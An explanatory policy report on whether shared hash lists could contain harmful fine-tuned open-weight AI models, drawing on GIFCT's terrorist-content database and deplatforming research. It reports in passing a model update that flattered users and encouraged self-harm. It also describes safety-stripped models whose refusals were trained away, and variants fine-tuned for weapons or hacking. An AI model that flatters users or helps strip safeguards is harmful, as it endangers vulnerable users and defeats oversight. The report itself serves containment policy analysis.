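# Can Shared Hash Lists Contain Dangerous Fine-Tuned AI Models?

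## What are hash lists, open-weight models and fine-tuned variants?

Hash sharing lets technology companies help one another recognise banned files without passing the files around. When one company removes a terrorist video or an image of child sexual abuse, its software computes a short code from the file, called a hash, and adds it to a list. Other companies check their users' uploads against that list. Several such lists exist for child sexual abuse material, one for terrorist content and one for intimate images shared without consent, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

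AI models are files too, and some raise a similar problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and some people have produced versions that make sexual images of real people, answer requests that the original refused, or help with attacks. Whether a shared list could work for these models as it does for videos depends on how hashes work, what kind of file a model is, and what "containing" a model means.

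### Hashes and hash lists

Suppose a moderator at a video site removes a terrorist group's recruitment film. The site's software runs the file through a hash function, a fixed procedure that always turns the same file into the same code, and the site adds the code to the shared list. A week later, someone uploads the same file to another company's app. The app's software computes the code, finds it on the list and blocks the upload. The second company can do this without receiving the film from the first or learning who posted it there. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, describes the check in *Separating fact from fiction* as asking "is this number in the database".

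The block in this example need not be automatic. Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes the terrorist-content database that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs for its member companies. When a file matches a hash in that database, it is flagged for review, and each company applies its own rules. Nobody can easily rebuild the film from its hash, so a list can be shared where the material itself could not.

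Hash functions come in two kinds, and the difference matters for AI models. A cryptographic hash changes completely if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Ofcom calls this the avalanche effect. It makes a match very nearly proof that two files are identical, but a film trimmed by a second or saved in another format no longer matches the original. In Thorley's terms, cryptographic hashes have very high precision and low recall, meaning they almost never flag the wrong file but miss every altered copy of the right one.

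A perceptual hash stays similar when someone slightly alters the image or video. In a simple example from Ofcom, the software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the shade within each square, then writes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the overall average. The result is the 25-digit string 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If someone brightens the whole picture evenly, the overall average rises with the squares, so the string hardly changes. A small crop might change two digits. A company that accepts up to three differing digits would still count the cropped picture as a match, but one that requires all 25 to match would miss it.

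Loosening that threshold means missing fewer altered copies but wrongly matching more innocent pictures, and no known perceptual hash avoids both errors. Perceptual hashes also don't identify a picture's subject. Ofcom notes that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

A cryptographic hash works on any file, so a company can compute one for an AI model as easily as for a film. Perceptual hashing does not apply to models in the same way, because it relies on visible resemblance and model weights have no appearance. The nearest substitute is a model fingerprint, which researchers compute from a model's weights or behaviour in the hope that it will survive changes to the file.

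### Open weights and what people make from them

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights as a file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model without the developer's oversight.

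The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes. The main file of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, an image generator with 32 billion weights, takes up 64.4 gigabytes (GB), or two bytes per weight. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives a size of 1.56 terabytes for a language model from China with 2.8 trillion weights. FLUX.2-dev's main file fits on an ordinary laptop's drive, and the larger model fits on a cheap external disk, though running it takes far more than a home computer.

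Once someone else has downloaded a copy of a model, the developer cannot get it back. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that if someone finds a weakness in a released model, the company has no way "to fully withdraw all copies". The company's licences forbid unlawful use, and it sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models, but neither step removes files from private machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Deleting the official page would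 have made that model harder to find, but every existing copy would have kept working.

The harder problem for a hash list is that people modify their copies. Hugging Face is the largest host of open models, and its *Hub documentation* describes four kinds of model derived from another: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For example, someone who wants better pictures of livestock might train an image model on photographs of cows. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a new file as large as the original.

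An adapter is a cheaper way to much the same end. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the usual method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Where full fine-tuning would change a matrix W directly, LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W; the adapted model then computes with

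W + BA

in place of W. The saving comes from the thinness. One such matrix in GPT-3, the language model that Hu and colleagues used as their large example, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With B four columns wide and A four rows deep, the two together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the model's matrices, and the file they had to save for each new task fell from 350 GB to 35 megabytes (MB). For smaller models the add-on is smaller still: Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a 6.3 MB adapter for a language model of about 700 MB. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but the base is usually a popular and perfectly respectable download.

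Merging can mean adding BA to W and saving the sum as a full-sized model, which replaces the separate adapter file. It can also mean combining two or more whole models into one, which then has several parent models.

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model is smaller and runs on ordinary hardware. At one common setting, a language model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 GB to about 4.5 GB, and one with 70 billion from 140 GB to 43 GB, according to the software guide *quantizing models*. The practice is routine: Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev NVFP4* is the developer's own compressed copy of its image generator, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that developers put quantised versions on a separate page to help users with limited computing power.

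These steps can be combined. In one harmless case, *FLUX.2 dev Turbo*, a user offers a faster version of the Black Forest Labs model. The user merged an adapter that somebody else had trained for speed into the base model, then quantised the result at three levels, giving files of 34.5, 26.7 and 21.0 GB. All three files descend from the same 64.4 GB original and do much the same job, but their cryptographic hashes would all differ from one another and from the original's. The user measured that merging the adapter changed the weights by about 0.065% of their size on average, whereas one standard method of compressing a model to about four bits per weight rounds them in steps of roughly 3 to 7%. The change that gave the model its new behaviour was so much smaller than the rounding error that the user had to keep parts of the model at higher precision to stop the compression from spoiling it.

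Families like this one are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One modest tree consists of a base model from IBM and 146 descendants. Nearly all of these models come from ordinary software development, and anyone compiling a list of dangerous variants would have to pick them out from the rest.

### The dangerous variants

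The most visible targets are image adapters that people train to sexualise real adults or children. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants for producing pictures of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million total downloads since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the subjects were not famous (one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers). Not every variant was advertised for sexual use, but many had tags or descriptions that suggested it. A person can make such an adapter with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

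Evidence about models that generate child sexual abuse imagery comes mainly from analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that British law permits to view such material. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that one dark-web forum offered 202 models in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims. The total number of models is surely higher, since offenders also keep them on offline devices and trade them over encrypted networks that the analysts cannot see.

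Safety-stripped models are language models that somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Developers train refusal into a model's weights, and further training can undo it. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of open-weight models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed at about 7,000. Casper and colleagues also point to experiments in which even benign fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. The boundary of this category is therefore unclear, because a model can lose some of its refusals without anyone intending it.

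The remaining group is models fine-tuned to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A safety-stripped model will provide whatever the original had learned but refused to share. A model in this group has had extra training in the harmful task itself, so it may be able to do things the original could not. This difference matters because some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which this markedly reduced a model's knowledge. Removing such a model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge, but training it on the omitted material might. They also cite research that identified variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but there is much less public evidence about these than about image adapters, and less about weapons than about hacking.

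### What containment could mean

A hash list could "contain" these variants in any of three senses. The weakest is reducing casual access, so that a person who searches a well-known host, or follows a link to it, no longer finds the variant. A list can achieve this completely even if copies remain elsewhere. A stronger sense is reducing the number of copies, so that fewer people hold the file and fewer places offer it. Nobody can delete the copies on private disks, so in practice this mostly means slowing the spread. The strongest sense is preventing a determined actor with time, some skill and perhaps money from getting the variant or making an equivalent. This fails if even one copy survives where the actor can get it.

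Each later finding has to be judged against these aims, because the same result can be a success for one and a failure for another. Which aim matters most also depends on the harm. IWF describes a Romanian high-school student who used deepfake technology to make fake nude images of 11 classmates. Making such tools harder for casual users to get might well have prevented this. For a model that gives real help in building a weapon, stopping thousands of casual users from finding it does little good if one committed person still can.

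A banned video does most of its harm when people see it, so each blocked upload spares some viewers, even if other copies survive. Abuse images also hurt the people in them by continuing to circulate, but each removal reduces that circulation too. A model does harm through the material it produces, and a single download lets its owner keep producing more offline, with no further contact with the host. IWF writes that custom models turn one instance of abuse into a "renewable, tradeable commodity", and the charity's chief executive, Kerry Smith, says in IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* that offenders can in effect own machines "to make whatever they want to see". Blocking the file a month after its release does not stop people who downloaded it in the first week from using it. The pictures they make with it are new, so their hashes are not yet on any list when the pictures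 reach a platform.

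## What has the shared database of terrorist content achieved?

Technology companies have pooled hashes of terrorist content since 2016, which offers a precedent for a shared list of AI models. The database is run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up in 2017. GIFCT's *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (2021) explains that the database at first covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports 39 members at the end of 2025 and names 23 companies and services that were using the database or connecting to it.

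### From one company's removal to another's decision

A company that wants to use the database signs an information-sharing agreement. It can then add hashes of terrorist files it finds on its own service, and GIFCT's staff can add hashes too. Each hash has labels that describe the content.

The file must qualify under one of three rules in GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). It can come from a terrorist group on the UN list. It can be something that an attacker or accomplice produced, if the attack led GIFCT to activate its emergency procedure. Or it can pass a set of tests that GIFCT calls behavioural. To pass them, the content must not be produced by a government body, must carry a recognisable mark of a violent extremist movement, such as a logo or slogan, and must call for violence. The movement must also have hatred of a protected group among its core beliefs. GIFCT added this third rule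 mainly to admit attackers' manifestos and the branded publications of neo-Nazi and white supremacist groups. A reviewer can apply most of these tests by looking at the file.

About 92% of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour. Of these, roughly three-quarters concern the glorification of terrorist acts, 16% graphic violence, 6% recruitment and instruction, and 2% imminent threats. About 13% of all hashes are labelled with a particular attack, so some have both kinds of label.

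According to GIFCT's page on the database, it accepts cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, and perceptual hashes, such as PDQ and TMK. PDQ works on images and TMK on videos. Thorley also describes a method that GIFCT introduced to catch manifestos by comparing the text inside PDFs. Thorley called audio a gap in 2023, and GIFCT still listed it as something to examine in 2026.

Members review matches under their own policies, usually with a person checking them, so one service may remove a listed video that another leaves up.

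### What the size of the database means

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, covering some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT's report for 2024 gave the same total of 408,000 items, up from 370,000 a year earlier. The number of hashes still rose by about 123,500 during 2025. Most of the growth probably came from further versions of items already on the list, though members also delete hashes, so some new items could have replaced deleted ones without changing the total.

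The database holds about six hashes for every distinct item. Three attacks account for more than a tenth of all hashes: 119,764 are for the video of a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, and related material, 90,772 are for the 2019 Christchurch attack, and 46,280 are for the 2022 Buffalo attack. GIFCT interprets the hashes that members add after an attack as a sign that people keep making new versions to evade detection. Growth in the database may therefore mean that members are detecting more material or that more is being made.

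Tech Against Terrorism, a separate organisation, keeps a smaller list. It reports in *Understanding Hash List Sizes* that it has hashed 213,512 pieces of content with the help of an archive of 53,990 files. It explains that terrorist lists are smaller than lists of child sexual abuse material partly because whether a terrorist file breaks a rule often depends on context, and partly because child-protection bodies have had decades of legal backing and funding.

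### Emergencies

GIFCT's Incident Response Framework dates from 2019, after the Christchurch attack. It is the emergency procedure for new videos, which are not yet on any hash list. For most of the framework's history, its highest level was the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT's document *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions for activating it: a real attack, video by the attacker or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and actual or apparently inevitable spread on members' services. GIFCT's board had to declare the incident, after which members could share hashes of the footage.

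GIFCT activated the framework seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. (The list of past activations in the 2025 report has only five for 2024, leaving out Mumbai and Aleppo.) But the number of activations that allowed members to share hashes of an attacker's footage fell from four to two. The two in 2025 followed stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. In most of the others, companies shared information about attacks where there was no such footage to hash, or where the facts were still unclear.

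### Christchurch: 1.5 million copies in a day

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the company's account, reports that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in all before Facebook removed it. A user first reported the video 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted the company, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

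Facebook hashed the original Christchurch video and set its systems to remove similar-looking videos automatically. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. The upload check caught about 80% of the copies that Facebook found. The true share was lower, because Facebook missed some copies. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* showed Christchurch videos still on the site a year later. By then Facebook had reported removing 4.5 million pieces of related content.

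Facebook attributed the 300,000 to altered versions of the video, and found more than 800 that were visually distinct. A core group kept editing the video to defeat the matching software, but many other people altered it unintentionally by filming a television with a phone, recording their computer screen, or cutting the footage for a website. Facebook turned to audio matching to find versions that looked too different to match but kept the original soundtrack. Rosen contrasted this with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which mainstream media do not rebroadcast and ordinary users seldom share. Facebook's matching had worked well on that propaganda. Hash lists therefore work much better on a file that a small group shares unchanged than on one that thousands of people are altering.

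The figure of 1.2 million is mostly evidence for hash matching within one company, because Facebook had the original video and could have blocked most of those copies without a shared database. Any benefit from sharing would show up at other companies. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, says that Facebook passed more than 800 distinct videos to the other members through the database, but neither Facebook account gives the number of uploads that the others blocked as a result. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil-rights organisation, used a commercial search tool to find more than 12,000 examples of the video posted within 24 hours. This doesn't show how much sharing helped, because we don't know how many there would have been without it.

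Gizmodo Australia called Facebook's removal counts "vanity metrics" unless the company also published views and engagement. The criticism is fair for the 300,000 copies that got through, since each might have had no viewers or thousands. It is weaker for the copies that Facebook blocked at upload, because nobody saw those on Facebook. Blocking them was real progress on limiting casual access, the weakest of the three aims of containment, but people who went looking for the video could still find it.

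### Buffalo: three million views of one copy

On 14 May 2022 a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the shooting on Twitch, a live-streaming service that was already a member of GIFCT. Only 22 people were watching, and Twitch cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, according to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). One viewer saved a copy, which was enough for the video to reach millions of people.

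GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 that afternoon, a few hours after the attack, according to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). GIFCT reported on 17 May 2022 that the database had gained about 870 distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). BuzzFeed News, citing an investigation by New York's attorney general, reported that Meta automatically detected and removed roughly a million pieces of related content from Facebook and Instagram. The investigators still found the video 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter.

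The largest known audience was on Streamable, a little-known video site, where a copy had more than 3 million views before the site took it down. Streamable did not join GIFCT until 2024, and it is not on GIFCT's lists of database users for 2024 or 2025. Much of the traffic came from the big platforms. People shared one Facebook link to the Streamable copy 46,000 times, and Facebook left it up for more than ten hours. Checking uploaded videos against the database does not catch such posts, because they contain only a link. The ADL found a YouTube video that also sent viewers to a copy on another site.

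A million removals and 3 million views are compatible, because a file's audience depends on where the surviving copies are and who links to them. The number of removals therefore doesn't measure the number of viewers. Buffalo also shows that a list can work as designed on the services that use it while most of the viewing happens on a service that doesn't.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist who advises the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, was harsher. In the group's *GIFCT's Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question*, he blamed GIFCT for failing to stop the video despite the lessons of Christchurch. This seems to ask too much in the case of Streamable, which was not a member, because GIFCT is a voluntary body and had no power over outside companies. The criticism is stronger for Facebook, a founding member that took ten hours to deal with a very popular link.

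GIFCT has tried to close this gap with 2022 rules that let members share hashes of web addresses that lead to terrorist content, if Tech Against Terrorism has flagged the addresses. That helps with known addresses, but anyone can upload the file again and get a new one. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) found that Islamist extremists post the same content on several file-sharing services at once, so that some copies stay up when others are removed. They prefer familiar services with features such as anonymous uploads and end-to-end encryption, and do not seem to choose services for their weak moderation. Terrorist content remains available on file-sharing services despite hash matching. Mellea and G., writing as GIFCT staff a decade after the database began, call it exceptionally difficult to monitor links that people post elsewhere.

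### Has the database reduced viewing or recruitment?

The database exists so that fewer people see terrorist content, and fewer join a violent group or copy an attack. Those outcomes are different from outputs such as hashes, matches and removals. GIFCT publishes a fair amount about its outputs. The hash-sharing chapters of its reports for 2024 and 2025 count hashes, distinct items and labels. They give no figures for how many matches members found, how many matches led to a removal, or how many people saw material before and after it was listed.

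Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, wrote in 2023 that reporting the number of hashes was only a start and that GIFCT needed to measure the database's effect on its mission and on human rights. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) suggests recording how long GIFCT takes to activate its incident response framework, how many hashes of each type members add, and how long companies take to act. These numbers would show whether the response is getting faster. The handbook also has a section on how widely content spreads, which is closer to measuring what the database achieves.

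Neither annual report's account of the database includes an evaluation that compares results with what would have happened without the shared list. A study of the list's effect on viewing looks possible, because companies joined at different times. A researcher could compare how long listed videos stayed up on a service, and how many views they had, before and after it connected to the database, using services that had not yet connected as a control. This would require match and view data that only the companies hold. The effect on recruitment would be much harder to study, since people encounter propaganda in many places and few of them ever act on it. Research on the suspension of extremist accounts provides somewhat more evidence.

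The current case for the database rests on a plausible mechanism and on examples such as Christchurch. A service that checks uploads against a list will stop many copies that it would otherwise have to find one by one, and a small company can start with a list it could not have compiled alone. There is good evidence that matching works on a large platform. No one has measured how much companies gain by pooling their lists, and any claim about the effect on recruitment is a guess.

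### Secrecy, error and reform

People who worry that the database removes too much have also complained about the lack of data. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek and the free-expression advocate Emma Llansó were among its early critics, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, joined 14 other organisations in urging GIFCT to respect human rights. Those who think GIFCT removes too little have also criticised its secrecy, as the Counter Extremism Project did in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*. The group also notes that JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site with one employee, needed only about a month to start using the database with Facebook's help, and argues that other small companies could do the same.

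A shared database can spread one company's mistake to many others. Human review at each company is supposed to prevent this, as is a feedback system that lets members agree or disagree with a hash. Only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Most of that feedback was agreement, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so the rate of disagreement is not an error rate for the database. GIFCT first sampled and reviewed the hashes in 2022, but Thorley's account of that work gives no error rate.

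Some mistakes in the database may be impossible to find. GIFCT does not keep the original files, and members delete theirs when their retention periods end. After that, a hash can still match uploads, but nobody can check the original file to see whether it should have been included. GIFCT mentions this as a reason a member may choose to withdraw a hash, but does not require it. Tech Against Terrorism's reviewers can recheck the originals in its archive, but this means storing the material.

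There are good reasons to keep the list itself closed. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), advising on a similar scheme for child safety, warned that openness could help offenders manipulate the system, discourage companies from joining, and tempt governments to demand user data. GIFCT does not let governments into its database, according to its *FAQs*. Publishing the hashes could also expose some of the images behind them. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) showed that someone with consumer-grade hardware can rebuild a good approximation of a picture from its PDQ hash. GIFCT's database includes PDQ hashes, though GIFCT describes its hashes as impossible to reverse. These are not reasons to withhold totals for matches, removals and successful appeals.

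BSR also carried out a human rights assessment of GIFCT itself, which GIFCT published in 2021. GIFCT acknowledged in its taxonomy report that year that many of the people BSR consulted thought the database's narrow scope reflected a bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist content and too little to white supremacist content. Starting from the UN list had built this imbalance into the database, although the list had seemed neutral. GIFCT responded by allowing manifestos and branded publications into the database under the behavioural tests. Its 2025 figures divide the database by behaviour and by attack but not by ideology, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance has changed.

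Other reforms followed. According to its transparency report for 2022, GIFCT adopted a human rights policy, took over management of the database from the member companies and began to publish more about the database's contents. It also published a code of conduct for users of the database. In 2025 its members elected Discord and Twitch to the board, which until then had consisted of founding companies. BSR had recommended this change. X, formerly Twitter, was also a founder but had ended its membership earlier that year to concentrate on its own safety work.

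In 2024, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) carried out the most thorough outside review of the database. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* set out plans for about five meetings between April and October, at which START would review the inclusion rules with member companies and outside experts. START's report covered how members use the database and how effective the database and its rules are, and made recommendations on transparency and accuracy. GIFCT (2025) promised in February to carry out these recommendations during the year. It launched a members' portal that drew partly on the review, but there are few public signs of change in the database itself. The 2025 report still refers readers to the inclusion rules of December 2022 and gives no figures for matches. It leaves further refinement of the database to a group due to meet in 2026.

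## Did mass suspensions cut extremists' reach or move them elsewhere?

When a platform suspends an account, it usually deletes the account's posts and cuts its owner off from their followers. Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and Telegram have all done this to extremists on a large scale, and researchers have measured the results much more closely than those of GIFCT's database. This research can't show how well hash matching works, because hash lists act on files rather than people. But it can help show how removals affect reach, meaning how many people see or obtain the banned material, and displacement, meaning how many people carry on at another site.

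### Islamic State loses its public

In late 2014 supporters of Islamic State (IS) had at least 46,000 Twitter accounts, with an average of 1,004 followers each, according to *Daesh Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*. Twitter then began suspending them in waves. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State’s Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, tracked the English-speaking part of the network between June and October 2015. They worked from a list that one supporter kept to help others find friendly accounts. They collected the list almost every day for a month from 21 August, when it usually had more than 1,000 names.

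About 1.8% of the listed accounts disappeared each day, nearly all because Twitter had suspended them. At that rate, a list of 1,000 would lose about 420 accounts in a month if nobody came back. Enough people came back to keep the network from collapsing, but it stopped growing. The average number of followers per account stayed between 327 and 480 throughout the study and settled at around 350.

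Some IS supporters and some counterterrorism professionals had argued that suspension was futile because the user would open another account. Berger and Perez tested this on the four users who had returned most often. All four lost followers and posted less over the months, and they rarely regained their old numbers even when Twitter left a new account alone for several days. Supporters had found ways to create replacement accounts in bulk, but rebuilding a following was much harder.

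Four people are a small sample, and Berger and Perez chose them because Twitter had suspended them so often. The study also had no comparison group. Interest in IS may have been falling anyway, and some prominent members of the network had died in Syria. The drop from 1,004 followers to about 350 doesn't fairly measure the effect of suspensions either, because the two figures come from different populations.

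*Disrupting Daesh*, by Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, allows a rough comparison because it examined IS accounts alongside those of other jihadists on Twitter. *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, Conway and Lakhani's summary of the research, reported that Twitter was quickly suspending most IS accounts but not those linked to other extremist groups. IS could no longer keep a flourishing community there. The groups differed in other ways, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of suspension, but it does show that Twitter could put heavy pressure on one group while leaving similar ones largely alone. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017), which covers 845,646 tweets from 1,782 English-language accounts between February 2016 and May 2017, describes the decline as complex and nonlinear.

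Many of these people went to Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. By November 2015, the official IS channel in Arabic had more than 16,000 followers. Telegram then blocked 78 channels in its first few days of enforcement, and supporters retreated into unsearchable chat groups that newcomers could enter only with the right link. This made the groups harder to remove but much less useful for recruitment. Berger and Perez quote a supporter who complained that on Telegram "rarely would you find someone from general public following you". He or she urged others to return to Twitter and Facebook, where the public was, and said, "Let Telegram be like an archive." An old-style message board did even worse. It had 95 members when its administrators announced it in December 2015, gained seven more in three weeks, and was offline by February.

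### Two operations on Telegram

Telegram later became IS's main platform, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, led operations against jihadist networks there in October 2018 and November 2019. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter compared the two operations using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, CREST's official summary of their work, reports that the 2018 operation had only a modest effect and that jihadists posted more links to other platforms afterwards. The 2019 operation caused a large fall in posts, forwarded posts and links, which had not reversed by the time of writing.

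What happened to new channels helps explain the difference. After the 2018 operation, jihadists created 12 channels, which lasted 302 days on average. After the 2019 operation, they created 105, which lasted 14 days on average. The later channels were busier, with 56.8 posts a day against 4.6. Multiplying these averages gives a rough total of 800 posts for a typical later channel and 1,400 for an earlier one. So the jihadists were still trying to reach people, but their channels kept disappearing, and each time they had to gather their readers again.

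The 2019 operation also targeted the people who ran the network. BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* reports that dozens of channels stopped posting overnight because Telegram had deleted their administrators' accounts. These channels belonged to the Nashir News Agency, which distributed official IS propaganda. When CTC, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, interviewed a Europol official about three weeks later, hundreds of Nashir channels had still not recovered. Telegram had also removed IS channels after the 2015 Paris attacks, but GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that the company did not keep up the deletions.

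IS itself changed between the two operations, which weakens the comparison. It lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019 and its leader that October, and either loss could have reduced the flow of propaganda. National police forces also acted offline at the same time as the 2019 removals. Jihadists tried Rocket.Chat, TamTam, Hoop Messenger and other services, but data from Telegram cannot show how many readers followed them.

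### The audience left behind

Most people who see extremist material never join an extremist group. If a removal works, it should change what they see and do afterwards. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, checked this on Facebook. They studied six occasions when the company removed the known core members of a hate organisation, several hundred people, all at once. Each audience was the users who had interacted with those members in the previous month or had seen more than four of their posts. Thomas and Wahedi sampled a random tenth of each audience, 26,359 people in all.

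Facebook carried out the six removals at different times, so audiences whose organisation was still on the site could serve as a comparison for those whose organisation had gone. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, not on what the audiences were doing, which makes the comparison more convincing than a simple before-and-after count.

On average, people saw about a tenth fewer hateful posts per day, a drop of nearly half a post from 4.9. The number fell even when Thomas and Wahedi left out posts by the removed members, so the audience was not simply getting the same material from someone else on Facebook. The quarter of the audience that had seen the most posts from the organisation initially saw and produced more hateful content than before, but within two months both had fallen below their earlier levels.

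Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and nobody outside the company can reanalyse the individual data. They used an automatic classifier to identify hateful content. The study also covers only activity on Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that if the organisations had still been reaching their audience elsewhere, those people would have kept posting hate on Facebook. That is suggestive, but a person could read propaganda in a private channel and behave better on Facebook, where the risk of a ban was now obvious.

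Evidence from outside the original platform is scarcer. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) uses Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure the attention banned influencers received across the internet. That attention fell after the bans, so this group, at least, lost reach beyond the site that banned them.

The largest single purge came after the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe and colleagues, in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), followed a panel of American users before and after the bans. The panel had 599,686 members, of whom Twitter banned 1,361, or about one in 440, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.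 Misinformation on Twitter fell after the bans, and the number of panel members sharing QAnon conspiracy material dropped from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

It is uncertain how much of the fall the bans caused, because the riot, the bans and a change of president all came within two weeks, and many users whom Twitter had not banned also left. McCabe and colleagues do not claim to have separated these effects.

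Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied ordinary users over two years. They matched 1,778 Twitter accounts to the politics their owners had stated in surveys around the 2020 election. They scored each account daily by the political slant of the news sites it linked to, and used similar Reddit accounts to check for the effect of the news itself. Just after the mass suspensions, liberals and conservatives moved further apart, by roughly the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Over the following year the Twitter accounts drifted back towards the centre, but the Reddit accounts did not.

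The sample does not represent American Twitter users, and Buntain and Snegovaya collected no data between March 2021 and April 2022, so they can't say when people left. By the end of the study, 443 of the accounts were inactive or gone, and conservatives were the most likely to have stopped using Twitter. It is unknown whether those people became more moderate or moved to a site the study didn't cover.

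In another recent study, removing one group of accounts did not reduce the overall supply of vaccine-sceptical content on Twitter. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (October 2025) finds that the January purge cut the odds of vaccine content coming from the community that included Trump's account to about a seventh of what earlier data predicted, though part of the drop later reversed. But the preprint of the same research, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), reports that vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a growing share of all tweets about vaccines after Twitter began removing content and accounts, and that their posts spread more widely.

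### Where the banned communities went

To measure displacement, researchers need data from both the old site and the new one. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

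They fitted a straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it:

y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here y is the number of posts (or users, or newcomers) on day t, where days are counted from the move, and i is 0 before the move and 1 after it. The sudden change at the move is α, while β is the change in slope. For r/The_Donald, α was −14,416 posts a day, a drop equal to 55% of the earlier average, and the number of people posting each day fell by 65%. For r/Incels, posts fell by 73%. The drop in newcomers to r/Incels was larger than the earlier daily average, which is possible because the community had been growing fast and the model measures the drop from the level that growth would have reached.

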